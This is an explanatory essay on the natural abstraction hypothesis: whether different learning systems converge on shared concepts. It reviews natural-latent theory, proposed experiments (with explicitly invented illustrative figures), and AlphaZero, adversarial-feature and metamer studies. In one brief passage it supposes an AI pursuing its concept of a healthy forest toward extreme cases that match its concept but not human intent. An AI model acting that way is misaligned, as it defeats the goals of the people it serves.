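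A further claim is that different minds will actually use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell expect this on intuitive grounds. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so systems with limited bandwidth should tend to represent it. If they are right, then as researchers narrow the layer, networks that still predict well should discard other details and keep the latent in an easily readable form. At the narrowest width, discarding the other details is practically a mathematical necessity because nothing else fits, so the informative test is whether the latent is easily readable. A network that predicted well through a narrow layer from which no simple readout could recover the latent would be evidence against the claim.

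### Two agents who almost agree

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions, which no two trained systems do. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a 2024 post from the same line of work, shows that two agents can make nearly the same predictions, as measured by KL divergence, without having nearly the same natural latents.

The counterexample is a channel that takes in a million random bits and outputs a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the channel works and the output equals the input, but she gives a probability of 2^−50 to its being broken and outputting unrelated noise. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and gives 2^−50 to its working. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction, since 50 bits of evidence would turn one view into the other.

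For Alice, the million-bit message is a natural latent, because the input and output both reveal it. For Bob, the input and output are practically independent, so the empty latent, which contains no information, is natural. Both latents satisfy the conditions to within roughly a billionth of a bit, yet they differ by a million bits. A longer message can make this gap arbitrarily large while the divergence stays at 50 bits.

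Nielsen and colleagues found a similar result for networks whose outputs nearly match. In both cases, the KL divergence can be small even when the two sides represent very different things. In the agents' case, the divergence depends on how unlikely each agent considers the other's view, not on how much structure that view contains.

The same post considers several repairs, including measuring closeness differently and requiring a more robust kind of latent, which a standard resampling procedure can construct. In the channel example, Alice's and Bob's robust latents still differ by about a million bits in content, but the agents' inferences about the channel from a given latent value differ by only about 100 bits. A later addition to the post proves a general bound for robust latents, but the bound is loose and gets worse as the number of observed variables grows.

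Some readers doubted that there was anything to repair. A short paper reporting a decisive experiment can completely change how a scientist divides up a system, so perhaps concepts should sometimes change a lot after a little evidence. Another reader suggested that a realistic agent would keep a separate set of concepts for each possibility, with a probability for each, rather than derive one latent from the mixture. On that view, Alice and Bob have the same concepts and disagree only about which ones apply.

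This suggestion seems right for the channel, but it adds an assumption that tests would have to check. If two networks trained on slightly different data have different concepts, the difference might arise because one assigns a meaningful probability to a rare possibility and the other assigns it almost none. Average prediction error would hardly reveal this, so researchers should also compare the networks' predictions in unusual situations, and show each network data in which the possibility favored by the other is true. If the concepts still differ after that, the rare possibility doesn't explain the difference.

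### "Most systems" and "some abstractions"

Two other features of the hypothesis's wording together keep almost any single observation from refuting it. The hypothesis is that *most* cognitive systems converge, so any particular system that doesn't can be an exception. It also requires only that natural abstractions *exist*, so any particular abstraction that systems fail to share can be classed as unnatural.

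The word "most" becomes testable once researchers name a population of systems and a proportion. Suppose the claim is that at least 90% of generally capable systems in some class have a given concept. If that is true and researchers test 20 systems picked independently, they will find five or more without the concept only about 4% of the time. Five failures would therefore be good evidence against the claim. (Twenty versions of one company's model would not be independent picks.)

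*Abstractions are not Natural* challenges the existence claim by offering to construct, for any abstraction someone names, a system that lacks it because its senses, constraints or goals have been changed. One contrived exception doesn't refute a claim about most systems, but it is right to ask for specific abstractions. Readers offered the counting numbers, "underwater", "empty", "heavier", "atom", "food" and "agent". It isn't clear that all of these count as natural under the theory. If there are three unrelated objects on a floor, nobody can tell from any one of them that there are three, so "three" isn't redundant across the objects in the way that temperature is across chunks of gas. A defender who relies on natural latents should work out which everyday concepts meet the conditions for one before anyone checks which concepts networks have learned.

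Defenders can also retreat to the claim that the world abstracts well and drop the claim that minds converge. The critic compares this option to general relativity, which may be the correct account of gravity even though many intelligent agents will never believe it. The position is coherent, but it gives engineers no reason to expect a concept of trees inside an AI system. To supply that reason, someone would have to show that agents can't achieve their goals without the objective abstractions, or at least can't do so efficiently.

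A more constructive proposal came from Alex Altair, in the conversation that led to the critic's essay. He suggested measuring how quickly abstractions change as goals change. Small changes to a system's goals should hardly affect its abstractions, and a large change in abstractions should require goals that are exponentially different. One way to write this is

d(abstractions) ≈ k · log(1 + d(goals)),

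where each d is a distance between two systems and k is a constant. If k is small, the abstractions are natural even though no single one is universal. If abstractions change in proportion to goals, or faster, this version fails. The critic found the idea promising and had seen no work on it.

Both distances need definitions, and the pixel game shows that the choice of definitions matters. Suppose a player's goal gives weight 1 − λ to player A's scoring rule and weight λ to player B's. The two rules reward the same color for 18 of the 36 pixels and opposite colors for the other 18. The best final board is exactly A's for every λ below 0.5 and exactly B's for every λ above 0.5. A player under pressure to write short programs should therefore use "top half" at λ = 0.49 and "rim" at λ = 0.51, so a very small change in the goal changes the abstraction completely.

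We would expect a discrete set of concepts to produce jumps like this, since there is no concept halfway between "top half" and "rim" for a system to pass through. So a proponent who accepts 1b can't also expect every small change of goal to have a small effect. She could still expect jumps to be rare in agents that have to pursue many goals at once, because most of their concepts would serve goals that hadn't changed. One could test this by counting how many of an agent's concepts change per unit of change in its goals, averaged over many different changes.

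### Natural for which observer?

The most philosophical objection is that an abstraction can be natural only relative to an observer. In a published conversation with Wentworth, another researcher suggested that pressure seems natural to us because we care about large-scale patterns in a gas. An agent that cared about the exact position of one molecule would have no use for pressure, which gives practically no information about where that molecule is.

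Wentworth replied that such an agent has no choice about which abstractions to use. In air, each collision multiplies a small error in a molecule's direction by very roughly 200, which is the distance between collisions divided by the width of a molecule. Even a measurement accurate to twenty decimal places would be useless after about nine collisions, or around a nanosecond. After that, pressure, volume and temperature summarize everything the agent can infer about the gas from its earlier observations, including the little it can infer about its favorite molecule. If it cared only about the tenth digit of the molecule's position, it could do no better than guess, and it would need no abstractions of the gas.

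The other researcher answered that this argument starts from what the agent can observe. The agent's sensors can distinguish some states of the gas but not others, and pressure is a good summary of the distinctions that human-like sensors make. An observer with different sensors might need different summaries. Wentworth agreed.

One researcher argued that agents can extend their senses by building instruments, such as thermal cameras for infrared light. Two observers that keep doing this should end up able to distinguish much the same things, and their abstractions should become more similar too. The other researcher found this reasonable but wanted a quantitative argument, since the original sensors might still have some influence. He also suggested defining an abstraction as natural if it is a good summary for observers on average, although this would help little if observers differed a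 lot.

Observer-dependence therefore doesn't refute the hypothesis, but it changes which observations would. Two systems with different sensors may start with different abstractions. The hypothesis predicts that the difference will shrink as each system gains instruments that detect what the other can detect, even if the two never communicate. In the two-camera example, one could give the black-and-white system more and more filters and a variety of tasks in which color helps. If it learned to do all of these tasks well but still divided up the colors in a way that nobody could translate into the other system's concepts, its original camera could no longer explain the difference, and the result would count against the hypothesis.

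## Experimental designs that tell the explanations apart

If the systems with the two cameras ended up with the same concept of color, the cause could still be their shared architecture, objective or optimizer. Giving them different architectures would rule out only the first of these explanations. A factorial experiment tests all three together. Researchers train systems with every combination of the factors, then compare pairs of systems by how many factors they share.

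### Eighty systems in one workshop

Suppose a team simulates a workshop full of gears, brackets and falling tools, and picks two versions of each factor:

- Data source: video from an infrared camera, or readings from touch and heat sensors on a moving arm.
- Architecture: a recurrent network or a transformer.
- Objective: predict the next reading, or keep the machines running.
- Optimizer: gradient descent or an evolutionary search.

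This gives 16 recipes. Five seeds per recipe give 80 systems and 3,160 pairs. To compare two systems, the team records the same few thousand moments with the camera and the sensors, gives each system the kind of recording it uses, and computes a similarity score. The team calibrates the score by shuffling, so that chance similarity scores zero. The results below are invented.

| Factors shared, besides the workshop | Pairs | Average calibrated similarity |
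|---|---|---|
| All four (only the seed differs) | 160 | 0.80 |
| Three | 800 | 0.55 |
| Two | 1,200 | 0.36 |
| One | 800 | 0.22 |
| None | 200 | 0.14 |

Of the factors the experiment varied, the pairs in the last row share only the environment, so the structure of the world alone can account for a score of at most 0.14. The true figure may be lower because the pairs also share things the experiment didn't vary. All 80 systems are artificial networks, and the same people built the workshop and chose the moments to compare. The limit also applies only to this score and to systems of this size, and larger systems might agree more.

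The averages in the middle rows hide which factors matter. Here are the pairs that differ in both architecture and optimizer:

| | Different objective | Same objective |
|---|---|---|
| Different data | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Same data | 0.28 | 0.68 |

Sharing the data alone adds 0.14, and sharing the objective alone adds 0.06. If the two effects just added up, sharing both would give 0.34. The actual figure is 0.68, so half of it comes from an interaction, an additional effect of sharing both. For example, two systems that predict the next frame of the same video may both learn to track a reflection on the lens. The reflection would be absent from another camera's video, and a system with a different objective could ignore it.

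Because of the interaction, the size of the data's effect depends on what else the recipes share. Changing the data would lower similarity by 0.48 if the two recipes initially differed only in architecture and optimizer, but sharing the data would raise it by only 0.14 if they initially shared nothing. This may be one reason single-factor studies disagree. For instance, *The Triangle of Similarity* found that architecture was the main predictor of similarity among vision models, while Ciernik and colleagues found that the objective mattered more for how consistent similarity was across datasets.

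In the closest real experiment, *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025), Li, Vu and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers, image-generating networks and small language models, with 10 seeds per setting for images and 6 for text. In one series, both networks learned the same classes, and the researchers varied the share of training examples the networks had in common. In another, they varied the share of classes in common. Similarity rose with both kinds of overlap in nearly all the models and datasets, and combining them had the strongest effect.

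Networks that share more classes also share more pictures, so Li and colleagues built a dataset that separates the two. Every picture shows a colored shape and a digit. Both networks train on the same pictures, and only the labels vary. At the lowest overlap, one network learns the 8 shapes and the other the 10 digits. At the highest, both learn all 800 combinations of shape, digit and color. But the number of classes rises with the overlap, which is another confound. Networks that have to encode everything in a picture may have less room to differ, whatever their tasks. With a fourth attribute, such as background texture, two networks could each learn about 80 classes with no attribute in common.

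Wu and colleagues crossed architecture with objective while keeping the training images fixed. Together, the two studies cover three of the four factors, but neither covers all three.

### Why 3,160 pairs are not 3,160 observations

Each of the 80 systems appears in 79 pairs. If one of them trained badly, it lowers 79 scores. A simple model of this is

s_ij = μ + a_i + a_j + e_ij,

where s_ij is the similarity of systems i and j, μ is the overall average, a_i is how much system i tends to agree with all the others, and e_ij is whatever is peculiar to the pair. Suppose a and e both have a standard deviation of 0.05. Someone who treated the pairs as independent would calculate a standard error of about 0.0015 for the overall average. The correct figure is about 0.011, roughly seven times as large, because the average really rests on 80 systems.

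The usual remedy is to resample whole systems, along with all their pairs, when estimating uncertainty. Systems with the same recipe also resemble each other, so resampling whole recipes is safer still. More seeds would make the figures for these 16 recipes more precise, but they wouldn't help predict what a third architecture would do. A team with a fixed budget is therefore usually better off adding more varied recipes than more seeds.

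### Raising the dose

Researchers can raise the systems' capacity or amount of training in steps and check whether agreement rises as predicted. Similarly, medical researchers have more confidence in a drug if larger doses work better.

The pairs that share only the workshop matter most. If limited capacity holds their agreement at 0.14, making every system ten times larger should raise it and narrow the gap between the last row and the first. If the agreement comes from shared recipes, larger systems may agree more in the upper rows while the last row stays where it is. The team should vary size and training time separately, since a large network that has trained too briefly may look like a small one. It should also make the workshop richer as the networks grow, or the largest ones may memorize it.

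Wider networks also agreed more when Nielsen and colleagues trained them on arbitrary classes, so a rising curve alone isn't enough to support the hypothesis. The workshop experiment needs a comparison task with arbitrary labels. Only a steeper rise in the workshop than in the comparison task would support the hypothesis.

### Changing the world

In the workshop, heat flows between parts that touch, so a gear and the bracket beside it have nearly the same temperature. The team could remove this regularity by giving every small patch of metal its own random temperature. Each heat sensor would record the same range of readings as before, but no reading would help predict another. Temperature would no longer be a natural abstraction, so systems trained in the altered workshop should not learn the concept of an object's temperature. The training recipes would stay the same, so they couldn't explain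 why the concept was missing.

The team could also add a regularity that people have no word for. For example, objects could carry an invisible quantity that they exchange when they collide, whose total never changes, and that slightly affects how they bounce. If systems from all 16 recipes come to encode this quantity, they can't have absorbed the concept from human data.

Networks are already known to respond to regularities in their data, so the appearance of the new variable would be weak evidence by itself. It would be more informative to see whether different recipes lead to the same variable. Many blends of the new quantity with mass or speed might predict the bounces equally well, and if each recipe produced a different blend, that would count against discreteness.

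Two controls are important. The first is a change of similar size that leaves the regularity intact, such as converting every reading to a different scale, which the concept of temperature should survive. The second tests whether the network uses the temperature that a readout recovers, since a readout may recover an object's average temperature even from a network that just passes its inputs along. For this control, the team should also alter the network's activity in the direction that encodes one object's temperature, such as a gear's, and check whether its prediction for another object, such as a bracket, changes.

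Experiments like this are much easier in a simulation than with photographs. When Raugel and colleagues replaced everyday photographs with satellite or microscope images, they changed thousands of regularities at once, so the resulting differences can't be traced to any one of them.

### Teaching one system's concept to another

Concept transfer is the most direct test of subclaim 1c, that general-purpose systems can learn all the natural abstractions. Researchers find a concept that one system has and another lacks, teach it to the second system with a few examples, and test that system on new examples. For comparison, they also need to measure how much that system improves after the same amount of unrelated teaching and how quickly it learns an arbitrary concept of equal difficulty.

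The best-known attempt used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) had found many strong correspondences between the program's representations and human chess concepts. These can't come from human games, because AlphaZero never trained on any. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) then looked for concepts the program had that people lacked.

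AlphaZero chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the line of play that the search preferred and an inferior one. If z⁺_t and z⁻_t are the network's activity after t moves of each line, a concept is a direction v for which

v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t for every t.

Among the directions that meet this condition, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which sets most of its entries to zero. (For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.)

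They then filtered the candidates twice. The first filter kept concepts that another network could learn. This student network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in less than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. It improved much more after training on such positions than after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second kept concepts that could be reconstructed better from the patterns of activity in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games, and removed 27.1% of the remainder.

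Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
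|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

(The published gains for the last two are 16 and 6, apparently because of rounding and a missing puzzle.) Together, the players went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%).

All four grandmasters improved, but the study reports no human control group, such as grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions instead or took the second test without any teaching. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first puzzles may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general. They think this is less likely with players who routinely search for such moves, and they call the study a proof of concept.

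The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Of the 13 concepts, performance improved on 8, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If improvement and decline were equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 changes would be improvements about 5% of the time. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but its counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across concepts. The results for different concepts also aren't independent, since they come from only four players.

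A crossover design would have helped distinguish priming from concept learning without requiring more grandmasters. Each player could take both tests on six concepts but study only three of them, with different players studying different concepts. Priming should improve results on all six, while learning specific concepts should improve results only on the three the player studied.

For subclaim 1c, the result is encouraging but limited. People and AlphaZero share the game and its rules but differ in hardware, training and experience, so even a few transferred concepts are interesting. But the study can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the grandmasters received only those that had passed the filters. It also can't show that AlphaZero's concepts were unusually easy to learn, because it had no arbitrary concept for comparison.

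It isn't clear how new the concepts were, either. In one puzzle, White moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats it to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen later. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, but Schut and colleagues found the combination novel. They suggest that people and AlphaZero differ partly in which concepts they consider relevant to a position. If so, the study is better evidence that the two already share many basic abstractions than that people can acquire entirely foreign ones.

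### The experiments that Chan, Lang and Jenner proposed

In the AlphaZero study, the concepts came from inside one of the two systems. In the appendix to their 2023 review, Chan, Lang and Jenner proposed computing abstractions from the data instead, using MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits.

Their first experiment looks for the smallest summary that makes the pixels independent of one another. Researchers train a model to estimate how probable any picture X is, then freeze it. They start with a summary Λ(X) that copies the whole picture, and gradually shrink it by minimizing

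H(Λ(X)) + penalty · Σ_i I(X_i ; other pixels | Λ(X)).

The first term is the amount of information in the summary. Each term in the sum measures how much information the other pixels still give about pixel i once the summary is known. The researchers hoped that the summary would shrink to the value of the digit. Once someone knows that a picture shows a six, its top half gives little further information about its bottom half. The top half does still show the slant and thickness of the writing, so the researchers expected "digit value + style information" at best. If all the pictures showed sixes, the summary should contain only the style.

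The second experiment repeatedly redraws one pixel at a time, choosing its new value according to the probabilities implied by the other pixels. Only redundant information can survive many of these redraws. The optimistic prediction is that a slanted six turns into an idealized slanted six. If the surviving information matched the summary from the first experiment, this would also support the claim that the two definitions of a natural abstraction are equivalent.

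The three researchers noted several problems:

- The summary may encode the digit in a form that nobody can read, and it is hard to distinguish this from a summary with no meaningful content.
- The writer's intention, which explains why the pixels go together, isn't itself a variable in the picture, so the experiment can't easily test which information survives at a distance.
- The model of the pictures will be imperfect and may assign high probabilities to images that don't look like digits. The redundancy would then belong partly to the model.
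- The sum has 784 terms, which may be too many to optimize, and the procedure may not find the smallest summary.

They also pointed out that information repeated in just two places survives if only one variable changes at a time. A pen stroke is several pixels wide, so the neighbors of almost any pixel can restore it, and a lot of uninteresting detail might survive. Redrawing whole patches would reduce this problem, but someone has to choose the patch size.

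Chan, Lang and Jenner offered all this as inspiration rather than a finished plan. Wentworth liked the ideas and said he had run similar simple checks on networks trained on MNIST. He had also tried to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells that follow simple rules, but this basically didn't work. A related calculation on an image-generating network worked quite well. He hadn't written up either attempt.

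Even complete success on MNIST would mainly test the mathematics, because people designed digits to be easy to tell apart. The method would be more useful in the simulated workshop, where it could produce a list of abstractions before anyone trained the 80 systems.

### What to fix before looking

All these designs require choices that researchers should make before seeing the results. For the workshop, a team could publish the following commitments.

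| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Systems | 16 recipes, five seeds and three sizes, with every trained system reported |
| Level of description | Single variables, such as a gear's speed or temperature |
| Similarity measure | A linear translation fitted on half of the machines and tested on the other half |
| Capability threshold | An error on unseen tasks within 10% of the best system's, after equal practice |
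| Failure | At the largest size, fewer than half of ten listed variables translate between systems that share only the workshop |

More permissive similarity measures give higher scores. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) compared layers of networks using three kinds of translation. Similarity was lowest when the translation could only rotate the representation, higher when it could also rescale it, and highest when it could apply any linear map plus a shift. Similarity was also consistently higher when measured on a coarse task than on a fine one.

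The main analysis should exclude any system that misses the capability threshold, whether or not it agrees with the others. The team should also state how many exclusions would make the experiment inconclusive, since otherwise a high threshold could remove all the evidence against the hypothesis.

The failure criterion should specify which version of the hypothesis it would refute. In this example, it would refute a version of 1a in which capable systems mostly share the same variables, because the original 1a lets each system learn a different subset. A proponent who thinks that half of ten variables is too strict, or that the workshop is too simple to need those variables, can propose another number before training begins.

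## How proponents and skeptics read the same results

Nobody published commitments like these before the experiments now in dispute, so proponents and skeptics of the natural abstraction hypothesis have mostly interpreted the results afterwards. They often accept the same numbers but disagree about what the experiments would have shown if the hypothesis were false.

### Informal evidence and missing experiments

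When Chan, Lang and Jenner complained in 2023 about the lack of major tests, Wentworth replied that he had many pieces of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though not all in a form that would persuade others. He said the details he hadn't settled were exactly the ones where it is hard to know whether an experiment measures the right thing.

The problems later found with CKA and sparse autoencoders support this reply to some extent, since a large early experiment with either could have made researchers confident in a wrong answer. But doubts about measurement apply to informal evidence too. A researcher who notices that an image network seems to have a unit for trees is relying on his own judgment of what the unit responds to, and nobody has checked how reliable that judgment is.

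Chan, Lang and Jenner found the evidence mixed. They noted, as evidence for the hypothesis, that different convolutional networks often develop similar circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. They cited the seed studies of image features, BERT and group arithmetic as evidence against it. They also warned readers not to count Wentworth's theorems as evidence for most of the claims about minds. Wentworth had once described the claim that the world has low-dimensional summaries as basically proven, and he conceded that this was too strong.

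One of the three later wrote that he stood by the critique. He and Wentworth had hardly seemed to disagree on specific points in the comments, but he found Wentworth's writing "wildly more optimistic" than his own view.

Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also reviewed Wentworth's work in 2023. Much like Wentworth, he used a gas to explain the hope behind it. After a while, even a superintelligence can't predict one particle's velocity any better than a physicist who knows the average energy. Soares hoped that concepts like "window" might work this way in some weaker form.

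Soares found Wentworth's mathematics "oversold and underwhelming". His main example was a theorem about information that survives repeated resampling, which held only for infinitely many variables. He constructed a case in which the shared information in the infinite system differed from the value the finite versions approached. The theorem therefore did not apply to windows, since there are only finitely many. Soares thought someone could probably repair the theorem.

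Later work on natural latents addresses part of this complaint. Its main inequality allows for errors and applies to finite systems, such as Carol's two batches of 1,000 coin flips. Whether windows meet its conditions closely enough is still an empirical question.

### Convergence within one basin

A skeptical essay from February 2026 accepts the mathematics of natural latents but disputes the inference from it to actual minds. It also accepts that current AI systems converge, but attributes this to data recorded at a human scale, people's choices about what to record, and inductive biases that the networks share. On this account, today's networks have settled on one of several possible sets of concepts. A network trained only on simulations of quantum mechanics might settle on another, which nobody could translate into everyday objects.

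Proponents could reply that a network trained on every kind of data at once would still converge on a single set of concepts. The essay gives two reasons for doubt. People would have built all the instruments that collected the data, using human theories to decide what to measure. Physics also uses different theories at different scales, and these don't always fit together neatly, so more data might produce a patchwork of concepts instead of one consistent set.

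The second reason is weaker than it seems because the hypothesis requires a shared list of abstractions, and "electron" and "temperature" can both be on that list even if no single theory connects every scale smoothly. The first reason is hard to refute because, if any dataset recorded with human instruments counts as human-made, no experiment that people can run could count against the essay's explanation. The essay's quantum example is more useful because researchers could run it as an experiment. The galaxy results already count somewhat against the strongest version of the explanation, since networks trained mainly on everyday images encoded the masses and distances of galaxies. However, astronomers chose which properties to look for.

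### Electrons, effort and human values

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (June 2024), Wentworth guessed that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the alignment field, "basically rejects" the hypothesis. Yudkowsky had written in 2022 that the contents of GPT-3 were very likely alien and would hardly translate into human thought. Wentworth wrote that a 99% probability of doom is reasonable if natural abstraction fails, and he gave Yudkowsky's view a 10–20% chance of being basically correct.

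Yudkowsky's reply made finer distinctions than the 2022 passage. He expected an AI's concepts to match ours fairly well where they serve only to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised if an AI had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected a worse match for concepts about actions and what things are good for, and the worst for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, an AI might have no notion of "easy to understand", because easiness isn't in the environment and the AI may have nothing like effort. He considered both human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective.

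It is not always obvious which concepts are reflective. Another comment in the discussion listed "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as concepts that are not. A reader objected to "marriage", because after an annulment and a divorce a Catholic priest might say two people had never been married, while someone else would say they had.

About a year and a half later, Wentworth answered that an AI would of course not apply "easy to understand" to itself as people do, but it might still need the concept to predict people. He added that the first things he would want from a strong AI look like hard science and engineering, which shouldn't require many reflective concepts. He had also come to suspect that corrigibility isn't reflective.

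The two men largely agree about electrons. Experiments with photographs, molecules and galaxies can't settle their remaining disagreement, because those experiments involve no concepts that depend on the learner's mind.

A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* took a third position. He expects powerful AIs to understand people perfectly well but to use a different model of the world, because the human one can't achieve low enough prediction error. If he is right, AI systems' models could become more like each other and less like ours. Proponents usually welcome rising agreement among networks, but it would then be compatible with the outcome they fear.

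### Features that networks share and people ignore

In 2019, Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues studied adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that people hardly notice, but enough to make a network misclassify them. They proposed that the alterations change real predictive features that people don't use. For two classes labeled y = +1 and y = −1, they called a feature f useful if

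E[ y · f(x) ] > 0,

where E is the average over pictures x. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an adversary has made the worst permitted change δ to every picture:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

To isolate the features that are useful but not robust, the researchers chose another class for each training picture and altered the pixels slightly until an ordinary trained network assigned the picture to that class. They then changed the label to match, so a picture that looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with the correct labels.

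| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Accuracy on part of ImageNet (9 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, each class relabeled as the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Chance is about 10%. In the last row, every dog has the label of the next class, so a network that learned what dogs visibly look like would get ordinary dogs wrong. The new network must have learned something else in the pictures that also holds in ordinary ones. Different architectures picked up these features too, and those that learned more from the altered pictures were more easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network.

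Some of the accuracy may come from copying the first network. In a published response, Eric Wallace showed that a network can learn to classify fairly well from another network's mistakes on unaltered pictures, because the wrong labels still contain information about how the first network classifies pictures.

Such fragile features could still be natural abstractions. Natural abstractions have to survive noise, and an adversary does far more damage than noise of the same size. If a feature is a weighted sum w · x of d pixel values, the worst change of size ε shifts it by ε‖w‖, while a random change of that size typically shifts it by only ε‖w‖/√d. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so the adversary's change shifts the feature about 55 times as much. A feature spread over the whole picture could easily survive ordinary noise and still fail against an adversary.

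Both readings of this result are inferred from each side's general position, because no named proponent's reading of it in terms of natural abstractions is discussed here. A proponent can point out that different architectures converged on the same features, and that people might lack the senses for them, as we do for infrared light. A skeptic can answer that the networks converged on something meaningless to people, which counts against subclaim 1d and is a problem for any engineer looking for human concepts. Ilyas and colleagues published a view close to the skeptic's, arguing that the line between robust and non-robust features reflects human preferences, and that networks will become interpretable only if engineers build human assumptions into training.

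A 2023 follow-up by Ang Li, Yifei Wang and colleagues found that the fragile features were useful to networks trained on labels but transferred poorly to several kinds of self-supervised training, while robust features transferred well. The shared training objective therefore seems to explain much of the original agreement between networks. This makes the original result weaker evidence for both proponents and skeptics, since features specific to one training method don't contradict the idea that a wider variety of learners share human features.

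### Pictures that only one network recognizes

In 2023, Jenelle Feather, Guillaume Leclerc and colleagues asked which different inputs a network treats as the same. They recorded a layer's activity for a natural picture, then started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the layer's activity nearly matched. They called the result a model metamer, after metamers, which are colors that look identical to people but are made of different mixtures of light. They did the same with networks that recognize sounds.

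If a network shares our concept of a dog, a picture that it can't distinguish from a dog should look like one to us. People sorted such pictures, called metamers, into 16 categories. They generally recognized metamers made from a network's early layers, but many made from late layers were completely unrecognizable, whether or not the network was trained with labels. Other networks often failed to recognize these late-layer metamers too. Training networks to resist adversarial examples made their metamers easier for people to recognize, but didn't remove the difference between people and networks.

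This is compatible with the 2019 result, in which networks shared the features that people ignored, because the two experiments measure different things. Metamers reveal everything a network ignores, and two networks can share several features while ignoring different things. Suppose one network classifies pictures by color alone and another by color and outline. Both use color, so each can learn from pictures that contain the right colors. But a metamer for the first network needs only those colors, so the second won't recognize it.

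Feather and colleagues concluded that networks have peculiar invariances beyond those the task requires. A skeptic can infer that a network's "dog" covers patterns no person would call a dog. A proponent can point to the researchers' finding that the metamers other networks recognized were generally the ones people recognized. That is roughly what one would expect if networks and people shared a core of natural abstractions and each network added its own quirks.

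The proponent could also object that metamers almost never occur in nature, and that the hypothesis is about systems that learn from the same world. This is a fair defense of the hypothesis, but it does little to justify using it in alignment. An AI system trying to bring about whatever best fits its concept of a healthy forest is searching for extreme cases, and might find one that fits its concept but not ours.

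Both studies used networks that are now several years old. The fragile features and metamers reported in 2019 and 2023 can't show whether today's much larger models have the same peculiarities. A proponent who expects models to converge as they become more capable should predict how the larger models will compare with the older ones.

### What each side would have had to predict

The following predictions are reconstructed from the two positions. Neither side can claim credit for having made them in advance.

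| Result | A proponent should have predicted | A skeptic should have predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile shared features | They remain useful under other objectives and with other cameras | They depend on one objective or dataset |
| Metamers | More capable networks produce ones that people and other networks recognize | They stay peculiar to each network at any size |
| Vision-language agreement after calibration | Agreement extends to fine distinctions as models improve | Agreement stops at broad categories already present in human data |
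| Features from different seeds | Models differ no more than repeated measurements of one model | Models differ clearly more than that |
| The orbit model | It relies on force, or something equally general, in new tasks | It relies only on what helps predict the next position |

Wentworth and Lorell cite the 2024 comparison of vision and language models by Huh and colleagues as evidence of convergence, while the February 2026 essay attributes the same convergence to human photographs and text. Agreement nearly disappears in very large collections, which fits the skeptic's reading better. But the essay's explanation doesn't predict how fine the agreement should be, so a higher score would have fit it equally well. A proponent could reply that nearest neighbors can differ even when two models encode the same variables. This reply would deserve credit only if the proponent had chosen a test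 of shared variables before seeing the neighbor scores.

Results on seed variation mostly don't distinguish between the two positions yet. Skeptics can infer a problem for the hypothesis from Paulo and Belrose's published warning about autoencoder features. Proponents can infer instead that the instability comes from the autoencoders. That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that separately trained language models learn similar abstractions.

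Vafa and colleagues and Internò and colleagues have published opposing readings of the orbit-model test, but applying either reading to natural abstractions is an inference. The row in the table favors the skeptic so far, because a rough version of force could be read from the network but didn't guide what it learned next. The proponent's best reply is that one narrow task did little to make the network rely on force, though this reply would be stronger if someone had made it before the test failed.

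### The disagreements underneath

Some of these arguments persist because people defend different claims under one name. *Abstractions are not Natural* complains of a pattern in its author's conversations. When he said that many systems don't converge, the other person would agree, then move on to another part of the hypothesis without treating the point as evidence against it. He suggested dropping the name for a while and discussing what is true of the world.

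His readers offered different versions. One mainly emphasized redundant information in the environment and thought that convergence holds under a restricted set of assumptions. Another took the hypothesis to mean that the shared environment explains more of the agreement between minds than their internal similarities do. The second version has the advantage that a factorial experiment could test it. It would fail in the invented workshop, at least for systems of that size, because systems that shared only the environment agreed far less than systems that shared everything.

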